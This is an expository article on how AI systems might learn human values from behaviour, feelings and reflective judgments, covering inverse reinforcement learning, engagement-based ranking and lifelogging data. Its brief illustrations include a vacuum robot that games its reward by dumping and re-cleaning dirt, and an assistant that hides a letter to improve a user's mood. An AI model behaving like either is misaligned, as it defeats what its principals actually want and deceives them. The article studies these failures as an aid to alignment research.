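# Learning human values from records of human behaviour and experience

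## What it means to learn values from observed experience

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from records of what they do, choose or feel, instead of from a written specification. The system then uses what it has inferred to decide how to act. The idea took shape in machine learning around 2000 and is now studied mostly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want.

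An example from *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), by Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, shows what the task involves. A healthcare assistant observes a patient repeatedly booking doctors who spend longer explaining the treatment options, even when that means a longer wait. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. The patient may want to understand the options and decide, in which case the assistant should recommend any doctor who explains well, or may just like family doctors. The bookings fit both readings equally well, and more bookings of the same kind would not show which is right. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the patient prefers family doctors, it will steer them away from specialists who would have suited them better. The benchmark uses coincidences like this one to test language models.

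### States, actions and rewards

The patient's booking history is experience data, a term for any record of people living, choosing or feeling, such as action logs, conversations, first-person video, body signals and diary reports. Researchers usually divide such a record into states (the situations a person is in) and actions (what the person does in them). Here the state is that the patient needs an appointment and two doctors have openings, and the actions are booking one or the other.

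A reward function, the usual mathematical representation of a person's values, is a rule that assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation. One candidate for this patient gives a point for each minute of explanation and subtracts a point for each day of waiting. A second gives 20 points for seeing a family doctor, none for seeing anyone else, and also subtracts a point for each day of waiting.

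| Doctor | Explains for | Wait | Score if explanation matters | Score if specialty matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, family doctor | 20 minutes | 10 days | 10 | 10 |
| B, heart specialist | 5 minutes | 2 days | 3 | −2 |
| C, heart specialist | 20 minutes | 10 days | 10 | −10 |
| D, family doctor | 5 minutes | 2 days | 3 | 18 |

If the log only shows the patient choosing A over B, both functions explain it, but they predict different choices between C and D.

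Observing behaviour lets us estimate a person's policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. If the patient books A nine times in ten, the estimated policy gives A a probability of about 0.9. Inferring a reward function from that policy requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function and beliefs produce their actions, including errors. The simplest model assumes that the patient always chooses the option with the highest score, so it cannot account for the tenth booking. Less strict models allow for mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that nobody can infer a reward function from a policy without some such assumption, and that the standard ones treat people as roughly optimal with some noise. If patients book A because the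 clinic's website lists A first, or because they wrongly believe that B never explains anything, the same log is much weaker evidence about what they value.

### Why not write the values down?

Although it would be simpler to tell the system what to do, people leave things out of their instructions. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and got exactly that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs the myth with a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. That rule was sensible for every situation its designer had in mind, but the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

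A designer who specifies values by hand must list everything that matters and also decide how much each item matters. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), gives the example of a self-driving car. A hand-written reward function for the car needs an exhaustive list of behaviours (stop at red lights, stay off the pavement, avoid pedestrians) and a weight for each, so somebody must decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Most people drive acceptably without being able to state that number. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, attributes a related concern, "unforeseen instantiation", to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. People cannot anticipate every situation an autonomous system will get into, and the more freedom it has, the more such situations there are.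 The proposed remedy is to have the system learn values, which Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likens to the way children pick up values as they grow rather than having them programmed in at the start.

In reply to *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), an essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, a reader objected that an instruction to learn from human behaviour is itself a specification. Somebody still has to define which data count, how to interpret inconsistent behaviour, and how to infer goals from actions that are compatible with many goals. Each of those definitions can go wrong in the way Midas's wish did. The objection seems right, and it means that the designer still faces a hard specification problem, which is now to choose data and a behavioural model instead of listing values. That may still be a good trade, since a designer can check at least some assumptions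 about behaviour against more behaviour, whereas a value missing from a list tends to go unnoticed until it matters.

Written principles also have the advantage that anyone can read them, argue that they are mistaken and propose amendments. A learned reward function is typically many numbers inside a network, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such rewards generally have no explicit link to specific human values or ethical principles. The patient could object to a written line such as "recommend family doctors first", but has no way to object to a weight with the same effect because the patient can't see it.

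Principles often lack precision. McKinlay and colleagues count hundreds of guidelines for AI, too often written in non-specific language that developers interpret differently in different settings. A readable text also doesn't prove that a system follows it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe how the European Parliament used Anthropic's language models to open up its archives. The Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that Constitutional AI, its method of training a model against a written list of principles, yields value-aligned systems. Smart and colleagues report that nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

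Designers can also combine the two. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the objective a designer wrote down as evidence about the intended objective, interpreted in light of the situations the designer was considering at the time. A vacuum robot built this way would have some reason to doubt that its owner wanted it to dump dirt back on the floor.

### Where the idea came from

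Economists were the first to assume that a person's choices, taken at face value, show what the person prefers, which is the central assumption of learning values from behaviour. They call this the theory of revealed preference. For example, if a patient chooses to wait eight more days for fifteen more minutes of explanation, an economist can infer the rate at which the patient trades waiting for explanation without asking the patient.

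Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed a machine-learning version of the problem in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate write that IRL differs from most work on eliciting preferences because it deals with long sequences of actions, where what a person does now changes what they can do later. Ng and Russell were thinking more about apprenticeship and the study of natural systems, such as animals, than about AI safety. They also encountered the difficulty in the doctor example, that many reward functions fit any behaviour, including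 a useless one that gives zero to everything and so makes every policy equally good.

The safety argument came with Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning would pursue its reward, which is a different thing from what people want, and would often end up working against them. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead (a utility function plays much the same part as a reward function, but can score a whole course of events). The agent assigns each one a probability given everything it has observed, and rates an action by the average:

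expected value = sum over all U of P(U given the history) × U(outcome)

Suppose the assistant gives each of the two candidate functions in the table a probability of one half. Doctor C then averages 0 and doctor D averages 10.5, so the assistant books D. It would book C only if it were more than 80 per cent sure that explanation is what matters. If it could first ask the patient which function is right, it would book C in one case (scoring 10) and D in the other (scoring 18), for an average of 14. That is 3.5 points more than booking D without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience takes away less than 3.5 points. These calculations assume that the two functions score on a common scale, which nothing in the bookings guarantees.

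That incentive to ask is central to Russell's later programme. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a robot both receive reward according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In their example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person with no robot to teach does best by making two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that takes this as ordinary self-interested behaviour, with no prior leaning either way, will conclude that θ is probably well above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot infers near-indifference and makes 50 of each, worth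 50. People who know that a system is learning from them therefore have a reason to act differently than they otherwise would, which complicates the idea of simply recording what they do.

In 2017 slides, Russell condensed the programme into three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. *Human Compatible* (2019), as quoted in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, refers to "preferences" instead of "values". Russell looks to behaviour because people may not be able to put their values and needs into words.

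Research on value alignment commonly uses preferences as a stand-in for values. Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on the subject and found that 82 per cent did this, 9 per cent started from principles, and 79 per cent never defined values. Their sample consists of papers citing four works on training assistants and other systems from human feedback, which partly explains the high share using preferences. Still, the finding describes current practice with language models fairly well. People, or increasingly other AI models, compare pairs of answers. Developers then typically train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and adjust the language model to score well on it.

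### Copying behaviour and inferring what lies behind it

A system can also learn people's policy directly, and do what they would have done, without inferring their values. *Lifelogging for Alignment and Immortality*, for instance, proposes filming volunteers' waking lives from a first-person view and training a model to predict each person's next action. Imitation is attractive because it needs no model of how values produce behaviour, and its results stay close to things people actually do.

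Imitation also reproduces human mistakes. Shah's essay points out that it can at best match human performance. It also gives little guidance where there is no precedent. If the patient has never needed a heart specialist, the assistant has no past booking to copy, but it can still rank the specialists using a reward function that values explanation. This is why Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The advantage depends on having inferred the right function. An assistant with the wrong one carries its error into every new situation more effectively than an imitator would.

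Inferring a value is also different from adopting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose owner drinks coffee in the morning. The robot would not help by copying the owner and drinking coffee, or by taking on the owner's reward function and wanting coffee for itself. A useful robot learns that the owner wants coffee and makes some.

### One task or a whole life

Most of the examples so far involve a single task, as does most work on IRL. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner picks up the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner works out what the person wants over the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it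 after the person's death, and may choose quite different intermediate steps than the person would have.

The argument for ambitious value learning is that capable machines will make plans no human would have thought of, and judging such plans requires knowing more than someone's goals for a given day. Shah defines ambitious value learning as the search for an explicit utility function that a system could maximise to do better by people than they could do themselves. Shah treats this as a question of definition and waives all practical limits, even allowing experiments that place a person in any simulated environment with false memories of their life so far. Shah still expects it to be difficult and probably the wrong aim. Commenters added that a person who had lived a different life, or merely heard the same moral arguments in another order, might hold different values, so there may be no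 single function to find. The search could start from the person as they are today, but Shah granted that their values may be underdetermined from that point on too.

Christiano thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears to. A narrow learner could pick up some goals that bear on the long run, such as staying in control of one's AI systems or coming to understand better what one wants. It could also help people avoid errors while they deliberate, and leave the conclusions to them. This depends on the system robustly understanding "staying in control", which is much harder than understanding a simple concept like "Tuesday". Still, a patient can tell an assistant that it has misread what they want from a doctor, while nobody can make the equivalent correction about the far future. This gives anyone who has to build or judge a system now a strong reason to prefer narrow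 claims.

### The steps of the work

Researchers sometimes divide the inference of a society's values into three steps, which *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as identifying the relevant values, estimating how each member ranks them, and aggregating the results. A working system needs several more, before and after:

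1. The designers decide whether choices, feelings or considered judgments count as evidence of what a person values.
2. They choose what to record, and with it what the system will never see.
3. They obtain consent from the people they record, including those who merely walk into the frame.
4. They sample people and situations that resemble the ones the system will affect.
5. They infer reward functions, or something like them, from the recorded behaviour.
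6. They test what they assumed about people's errors and beliefs, because the inference depends on it.
7. They combine the values of people who disagree.
8. They test the result on choices that the system did not learn from.
9. They watch what happens once the system acts, since its actions can change both the situations people face and the people themselves.

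## Deciding which choices, feelings or judgments count as values

Suppose someone opens a video app at eleven most nights, meaning to watch for a few minutes, and puts the phone down at one. In the morning they regret it and say they want to give up the app. An assistant with a record of this could keep playing videos, stop them after a while, or block the app. Which it should do depends on which part of the record its designers treat as evidence of the person's values.

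Under revealed preference, the person's choices show what they prefer. They could have gone to sleep at any moment and usually didn't, so on this view they prefer two hours of video to two hours of sleep, and the assistant should keep offering videos.

Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it. Suppose the person rates their feelings on a scale where zero is neutral. They rate the first half hour of video 4 and the remaining hour and a half 1, but the sleep they lose to the later viewing lowers their rating by half a point for eight hours the next day. Multiplying each rating by its hours gives 2 points for the first half hour. The remaining hour and a half adds 1.5 points but takes away 4 the next day. On this measure, the assistant should stop the videos after half an hour.

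Considered judgment is what a person endorses after becoming informed and reflecting. This person has thought it over and would rather be someone who reads before bed, even if reading turns out to be less fun, so the assistant should block the app.

### What choices reveal

The main argument for relying on choices is that people have to give something up to make them. Someone who stays up until one in the morning gives up sleep, whereas saying that you value sleep requires no sacrifice, and people often say what makes them look good. Choices are also plentiful, and deferring to them stops designers from imposing their own ideas of a good life. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect some deeper aim.

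But people make mistakes, so their choices don't always show what they value. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Inferring their preferences directly from this behaviour would wrongly suggest that they want to walk in front of cars. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with more treats, which is unlikely to mean that they want fewer.

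Social media platforms apply revealed preference on a huge scale, because they rank posts by predicting what each user will engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

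Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so judging by their behaviour, they prefer it. But when asked, participants rated its tweets just 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, a tiny difference (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other side (0.24). Overall, the ranking's tweets made readers feel angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12).

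This is decent evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want when the content is political, but weak evidence that the two differ in general. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and marking a tweet "yes", "no" or "indifferent" falls well short of considered judgment. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by these answers. The new feeds were less angry and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

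Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how people can end up using a platform more than they want to, even if its owners care only about making them happy. They compare the owners to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping to be saved from eating any more. In their model each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a forward-looking side, "system 2". System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Whatever the user would otherwise be doing is worth *W* per item. After each item there is also a probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", that system 1 moves straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants. This gives:

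expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted and the second covers the extra ones that the user watches after system 2 has had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

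| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Someone who saw only the session lengths would think the platform was improving until the user left. Real improvement could produce the same log. If the platform had found content that held system 2's interest for 19 items on average, with no moreishness, sessions would also average 19 items, but the benefit would be 38 instead of 11.

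Making everything dull would not solve the problem either. If more moreish items are also better, with each worth 3 + *p*, the benefit rises from 20 to about 24.7 when *p* is 0.68, then falls. Designers who learn from engagement therefore need other evidence, such as a sample of users' answers about whether a session was worth it. Heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts are a warning sign.

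### When a person's choices conflict

That table includes only system 2's benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues openly adopt the long-run self's point of view as an assumption, but a person's choices may not support it. For example, the late-night viewer might choose to set up a block on Sunday afternoon, then make the conflicting choice to override it at eleven on Monday night.

Bernheim and Rangel work in behavioural welfare economics, which tries to say what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent. Under their rule, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never pick the second when the first is available. The rule treats the time of day as a circumstance of choosing rather than as part of the option. Since the viewer picks sleep on Sunday and video on Monday, the rule ranks neither above the other, and a planner who follows it has to accept either.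 But if the viewer never watches adverts when sleep or videos are available, the rule implies that replacing the videos with adverts makes them worse off. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that these rankings never form a cycle, even for someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A when offered them in pairs.

Asking the viewer which of the two choices should count doesn't settle the matter, because they would have to answer before Monday night, and their answer would be another choice made in advance, like Sunday's. Some people would say that we judge more clearly in advance, and others that we can properly appreciate a pleasure only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that we cannot decide between these positions from patterns of choice alone.

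They allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood their options. This covers the pedestrians looking the wrong way, and perhaps a viewer who has lost track of the time, but not one who checks the clock, sighs and carries on watching. The line seems sensible, but it leaves the hardest version of the case undecided.

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences would emerge if the shell were removed. Nobody has a psychological account of such an agent. In one experiment they cite, students who had been given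 a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake. In another, office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to choose an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, when asked in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier. Again, the inconsistency doesn't show which snack they truly preferred.

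Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy. A household that pays a higher tariff for identical electricity has made a mistake, because the cheaper tariff is better regardless of anyone's psychology. Defenders of purification think that many more cases are nearly as easy and can be settled without assuming an inner agent. If someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets every binge, their attitudes conflict, and we can ask what they would prefer if the conflict were resolved.

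This answers the charge of bad psychology, but conflicting attitudes can usually be made consistent in more than one way. The late-night viewer could stop watching, or could stop feeling guilty about a harmless pleasure, and either change would remove the conflict. Whoever purifies the viewer's preferences has to decide which attitude to keep, and should acknowledge making that choice.

### Measuring how experiences feel

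Another way to resolve the conflict is to ignore the choices and measure how things feel. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how the outcome feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient never remembers the shock, so uses both equally often. These choices suggest that the patient is indifferent between the toasters, but the gasp and quick movement of the hand show that one of them hurts.

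People with ordinary memories can go wrong in a similar way. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain and most participants could say which had lasted longer. A system learning from that choice would infer that people value the extra 30 seconds of pain.

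People judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all by its length. Among patients who had undergone a colonoscopy, the length of the procedure had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad they later rated it. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before, and this half remembered the whole procedure as less bad than the other half did.

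Memory can mislead in the other direction too. If two pleasant hours of video end with a guilty look at the clock, the viewer may remember the evening as worse than it felt, so the morning's regret is also doubtful evidence. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that forecasts are unreliable as well, because people underestimate how far they will get used to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Kahneman and colleagues therefore prefer to collect ratings during the episode and add them up over its length, as in the viewer's sum above. The total is valid only if each rating reflects everything that matters about that moment, including the effects of what came before it.

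Even if feelings could be measured perfectly, a serious objection would remain, because people can have the feelings without getting the things they want. Most parents would feel better not knowing that their child was in trouble at school, but would still want to know. An assistant that aimed to improve their mood would have a reason to hide the school's letter. Sotala notes that the brain handles "wanting" and "liking" by separate processes, and tentatively suggests that the values that matter most involve liking, since wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. This fits the viewer's second hour quite well, but it doesn't fit the parents, who want the news even though they won't like it. If a system aimed at feelings is failing in this way, people's mood ratings will improve, but they will object when they learn how the system improved them.

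### What people endorse on reflection

Considered judgment is attractive because the parents can explain what they want while knowing how it will feel. It also covers desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it, and neither a purchase log nor a record of pleasure contains that second desire.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to build reflection into value learning. In their first study, 21 people watched a computer-controlled character gather apples on a farm divided among several owners and commented on whether its behaviour was respectful. A language model then guessed which features of the scenes each person was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered. Another language model used the conversation to judge new scenes on that person's behalf. A second study repeated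 the process with 9 people and dilemmas for a self-driving car. Across the two studies, this method predicted people's judgments 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a similar system without the reflective conversation.

The result of reflection depends on what prompts it. Participants labelled the test scenes after the conversation, so if the model suggested that trespassing on an orchard might matter, the suggestion could have influenced both their labels and the system's picture of them. Some of the gain may come from the system predicting opinions that it helped to form. This would be consistent with Blair and colleagues' view that people facing a new kind of question construct their preferences as they think, but it would give whoever writes the prompts some control over those preferences. Designers can check for this by giving similar people different suggestions and comparing the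 results, which is especially important because survey answers are often unstable anyway.

### From what people want to what they ought to get

An older objection, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume, is that facts about what people do never settle what anyone ought to do. For example, the re-ranked Twitter feeds kept the attacks on the other side because participants had said they wanted tweets like those, but that doesn't settle whether a platform should supply them. Switching to feelings or considered judgments doesn't avoid the problem, because what people enjoy or approve of is also just a fact about them.

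Kahneman and colleagues deal with this by saying that their analysis applies where a separate value judgment has made experienced utility a relevant standard. If people ought to be spared avoidable pain, and the longer cold-water trial hurts more in total, then the shorter trial is better. The ratings support the claim that the longer trial hurts more, but the designer still has to defend the value judgment that people ought to be spared avoidable pain.

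One could also argue that an assistant needs no view about what is right, because its job is to find out what its user wants and its designers have already decided that helping the user is good. This works well for booking a doctor's appointment, but much less well when the user wants something that harms other people, because the designers then need a reason to refuse that they can't get from the user's behaviour.

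A more ambitious reply is that considered judgments are evidence about what ought to happen, as testimony is, because they are opinions on that question that people reach by weighing reasons. But these judgments can be wrong, as when many people in slave-owning societies thought about slavery and approved of it.

These replies leave room for value learning, but all of them still require people to choose what should be learned from the data. When choices, feelings and judgments conflict, collecting more of each will measure the conflict more precisely without resolving it. Milli and colleagues tried a version of their re-ranked feed that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. By adding this value of their own, which they stated openly, the researchers greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

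### Whether preferences should be the target

A 2026 survey of 94 papers by Smart and colleagues, led from Google Research, found that most research on value alignment uses preferences. It also found that 90 per cent of the papers treat values as measurable, 87 per cent rely on maximising some utility function, and 53 per cent treat values as unchanging. Only 3 per cent give "thick" descriptions, which describe a value in the context of the lives of the people who hold it.

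Two annotators read each paper. They agreed 89 per cent of the time about measurability and 75 per cent of the time on whether the paper defined values at all. They agreed only about half the time on whether values were static or whether descriptions were thick, so the figures for those two questions deserve little weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the fullest case against this approach in 2024. Smart and colleagues summarise that case as rejecting three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that a preference can be fleeting or misinformed, or can reflect what someone has learned to settle for. If the late-night viewer works long shifts and has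 no other free time, the two hours of video may show how few options they have. Even careful reflection might not reveal this, because people can come to endorse the few options they have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each system follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. Li gives the example of healthcare, where nurses may focus on the whole patient and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Averaging their preferences would blur this difference, but both professions accept principles such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. A system built for a hospital could follow those principles without having to suit every other setting.

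This describes how people judge a professional better than a list of preferences would. But someone still has to negotiate the norms, and Li warns that communities without the means to organise such discussions could lose out. A system that respects autonomy also has to find out what each patient wants. So designers still need preferences, and the approval ratings used to train assistants, as evidence even if they reject them as the goal.

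The evidence often doesn't include people's reasons for their choices. Li cites work by Edelman and colleagues, who warn that systems aligned with preferences alone can serve wants that come from manipulation or addiction. A viewer who is addicted and a viewer who is learning to cook may leave the same record of two hours of video a night. Designers have to collect something besides the choice itself to tell them apart.

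## Choosing what to record

The main kinds of experience data are action logs, conversations with assistants, stories and other text, first-person video, body signals, and reports that people make during the day. They differ most in how much they reveal about the options a person rejected, their beliefs and reasons, and their private life.

### Logs and conversations

An action log records what someone did and when, such as a booking, a purchase or a video played to the end. Logs can cover years of choices with real consequences, and they require no extra effort from the person. But a choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the alternatives, and many logs omit these. If a clinic stores only a patient's booking with doctor A, nobody can tell later whether the patient passed over doctor B or whether B had no openings that week. The clinic could easily save the list of openings the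 patient saw when booking, but it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Logs rarely include beliefs either. *Data for IRL*, an essay on what data value learning needs, describes a person who takes the long way round because they don't know about a shortcut. A system that assumes they know about it will conclude that they value something along the longer route. In another example, an agent fetches a key from one corner of a small simulated world, then opens a chest in another. When the data left out whether the agent was carrying the key, a standard IRL method wrongly inferred some reward along the path. A variant of the method handled this case much better, but not missing information in general. Short records can also leave the goal unclear, as with one unfinished path in the essay that fits six different goals.

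A fuller log would capture the whole screen. In a discussion below *Lifelogging for Alignment and Immortality*, a commenter describes recording their entire digital life, and the proposal's author replies that this might be enough to build a surprisingly good simulator of a person, because people spend so much of their lives on screens. Such a log would include the options on each page and what the person had just read, which is decent evidence of what they believed. It would miss most of what happens away from the screen, such as an overheard conversation or a joke from a barista.

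Conversations with assistants can reveal the reasons for people's choices. The patient might mention that a previous doctor rushed them into an operation, which booking records wouldn't show. An assistant that is unsure of the reason can also ask. However, people bring only some matters to an assistant. Someone who wants help with a resignation letter may never mention the argument at home that led to it. The reasons people give may also be ones they thought of afterwards, or ones the assistant suggested. The conversation usually ends before the person acts, so the designers don't learn whether they sent the letter unless they also have a record of what happened next.

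### Stories and other text

Stories contain bad behaviour that the author has marked as bad, which logs mostly lack. Few records of ordinary life include someone snatching a toy from a child, so a system that learns only from such records gets few examples of what people refrain from doing. In *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, Nahian (2023) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, to train models to classify situations from the strip, in words or pictures, as acceptable or not, and to identify the norm involved.

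Nahian then used the classifier to train agents in text-based game worlds. Each agent received one reward for completing its task and another for behaving acceptably, and each world offered chances to leave the task and help somebody. Nahian adjusted how the two rewards shaped the agents' choices. People judged the resulting agents to be better behaved, and the agents still did their tasks.

*Goofus & Gallant* is an unusually easy case because the reader always knows which boy to imitate. A crime novel may follow a murderer sympathetically for 300 pages, and a system that treats frequent actions as approved ones would learn the wrong lesson from it. Stories are also better at showing that something matters than how much it matters. A reader can learn from the comic that people should share and tell the truth, but will learn little about how to choose between keeping a friend's secret and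 keeping a stranger safe. Above all, the comic records what some adults wanted children to learn, which may not be what any particular person values.

*Lifelogging for Alignment and Immortality* points out that published writing is the end result of a long process of editing and inner dialogue that the reader never sees. Diaries and letters reveal more of a person's reasons, though the writer still chooses what to include.

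### Filming whole lives

The same proposal's remedy is to record the process as well. A thousand volunteers would wear cameras for 14 hours a day for five years to train the model that predicts their actions. The estimates work out as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Footage per volunteer | 14 hours × 365 days × 5 years | 25,550 hours |
| Total footage | 25,550 hours × 1,000 people | 25.55 million hours (2,917 years) |
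| Storage needed | 25.55 million hours × 3 gigabytes | about 77,000 terabytes |
| Storage cost | 77,000 terabytes × $10 | $770,000 |
| Cameras | $300 × 1,000 people | $300,000 |
| Organisation | five years of recruiting and logistics | $300,000 |
| Total cost | | $1.37 million |

The multiplication is right, but the assumptions are optimistic. One is that every volunteer records every day for five years. If a fifth of those remaining dropped out at the end of each year, the total would fall to about 1,960 years. The budget covers only one copy of the footage, and a second would add another $770,000, taking the cost past $2 million. It includes $60,000 a year for looking after 1,000 people and no pay for anyone.

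The total is about 5 cents per hour of video, and commercial collectors pay far more. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a garment worker who gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a head-mounted camera while she sews. Paying the volunteers at that rate would cost more than $35 million. Processing adds far more. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* puts the cost of capturing an hour of video at about 100 yuan, and the cost of getting that hour ready to train a robot at 500 to 700. At those prices, preparing all 25.55 million hours would cost roughly $2 billion. A model that learns from raw video would need much less preparation, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The figure of under $2 million is plausible for unlabelled video from unpaid volunteers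 who rarely drop out.

The proposal's bolder prediction is that first-person video will hold so much information about human thinking that any model that predicts the video well must use methods very similar to those of the human brain, and must extend them to new situations in similar ways. The safety case depends on this similarity, because it is the reason to expect such a model to be no worse than the people it imitates.

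The idea has some merit. Video would show a writer deleting a paragraph, which cannot be seen in the published text. A longer record would also help to distinguish between possible causes of behaviour. *Data for IRL* gives the example of somebody who becomes aggressive after taking a drug. A system given a record of only the aggression may infer that this person likes hurting people, but it could account for the drug if the record also showed them taking it. Similarly, someone who is polite to customers and rude to everyone else may be following a norm at work, and only a record that covers both settings would suggest this.

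A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately without reasoning as they do. Suppose a volunteer walks home the long way on 1,000 recorded evenings because they wrongly believe that the shortcut is closed. A model that represents this belief and a model that repeats the previous day's route would both predict those evenings correctly. If a friend then mentions that the shortcut is open, only the first model would predict a change of route, so the footage can favour that model only if it includes evenings like that. Five years of video will include more of them than a week would, but people's lives are mostly routine, and a powerful AI system may create situations that have no precedent in anybody's life.

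The author offers no experiment to support this claim, and concedes that behaviour alone constrains a model less than measurements of the brain would. A fair test would hold back records from the weeks after an important change, such as a new job or a bereavement, and compare the model's predictions with those of a simple rule that assumes the person will repeat their habits. If the model beat the rule only in ordinary weeks, it would have learned only routines. Beating the rule after such changes would be good evidence for the part of the claim that matters most for safety, which is how the model behaves in new situations, though it would not prove that the model reasons like a person.

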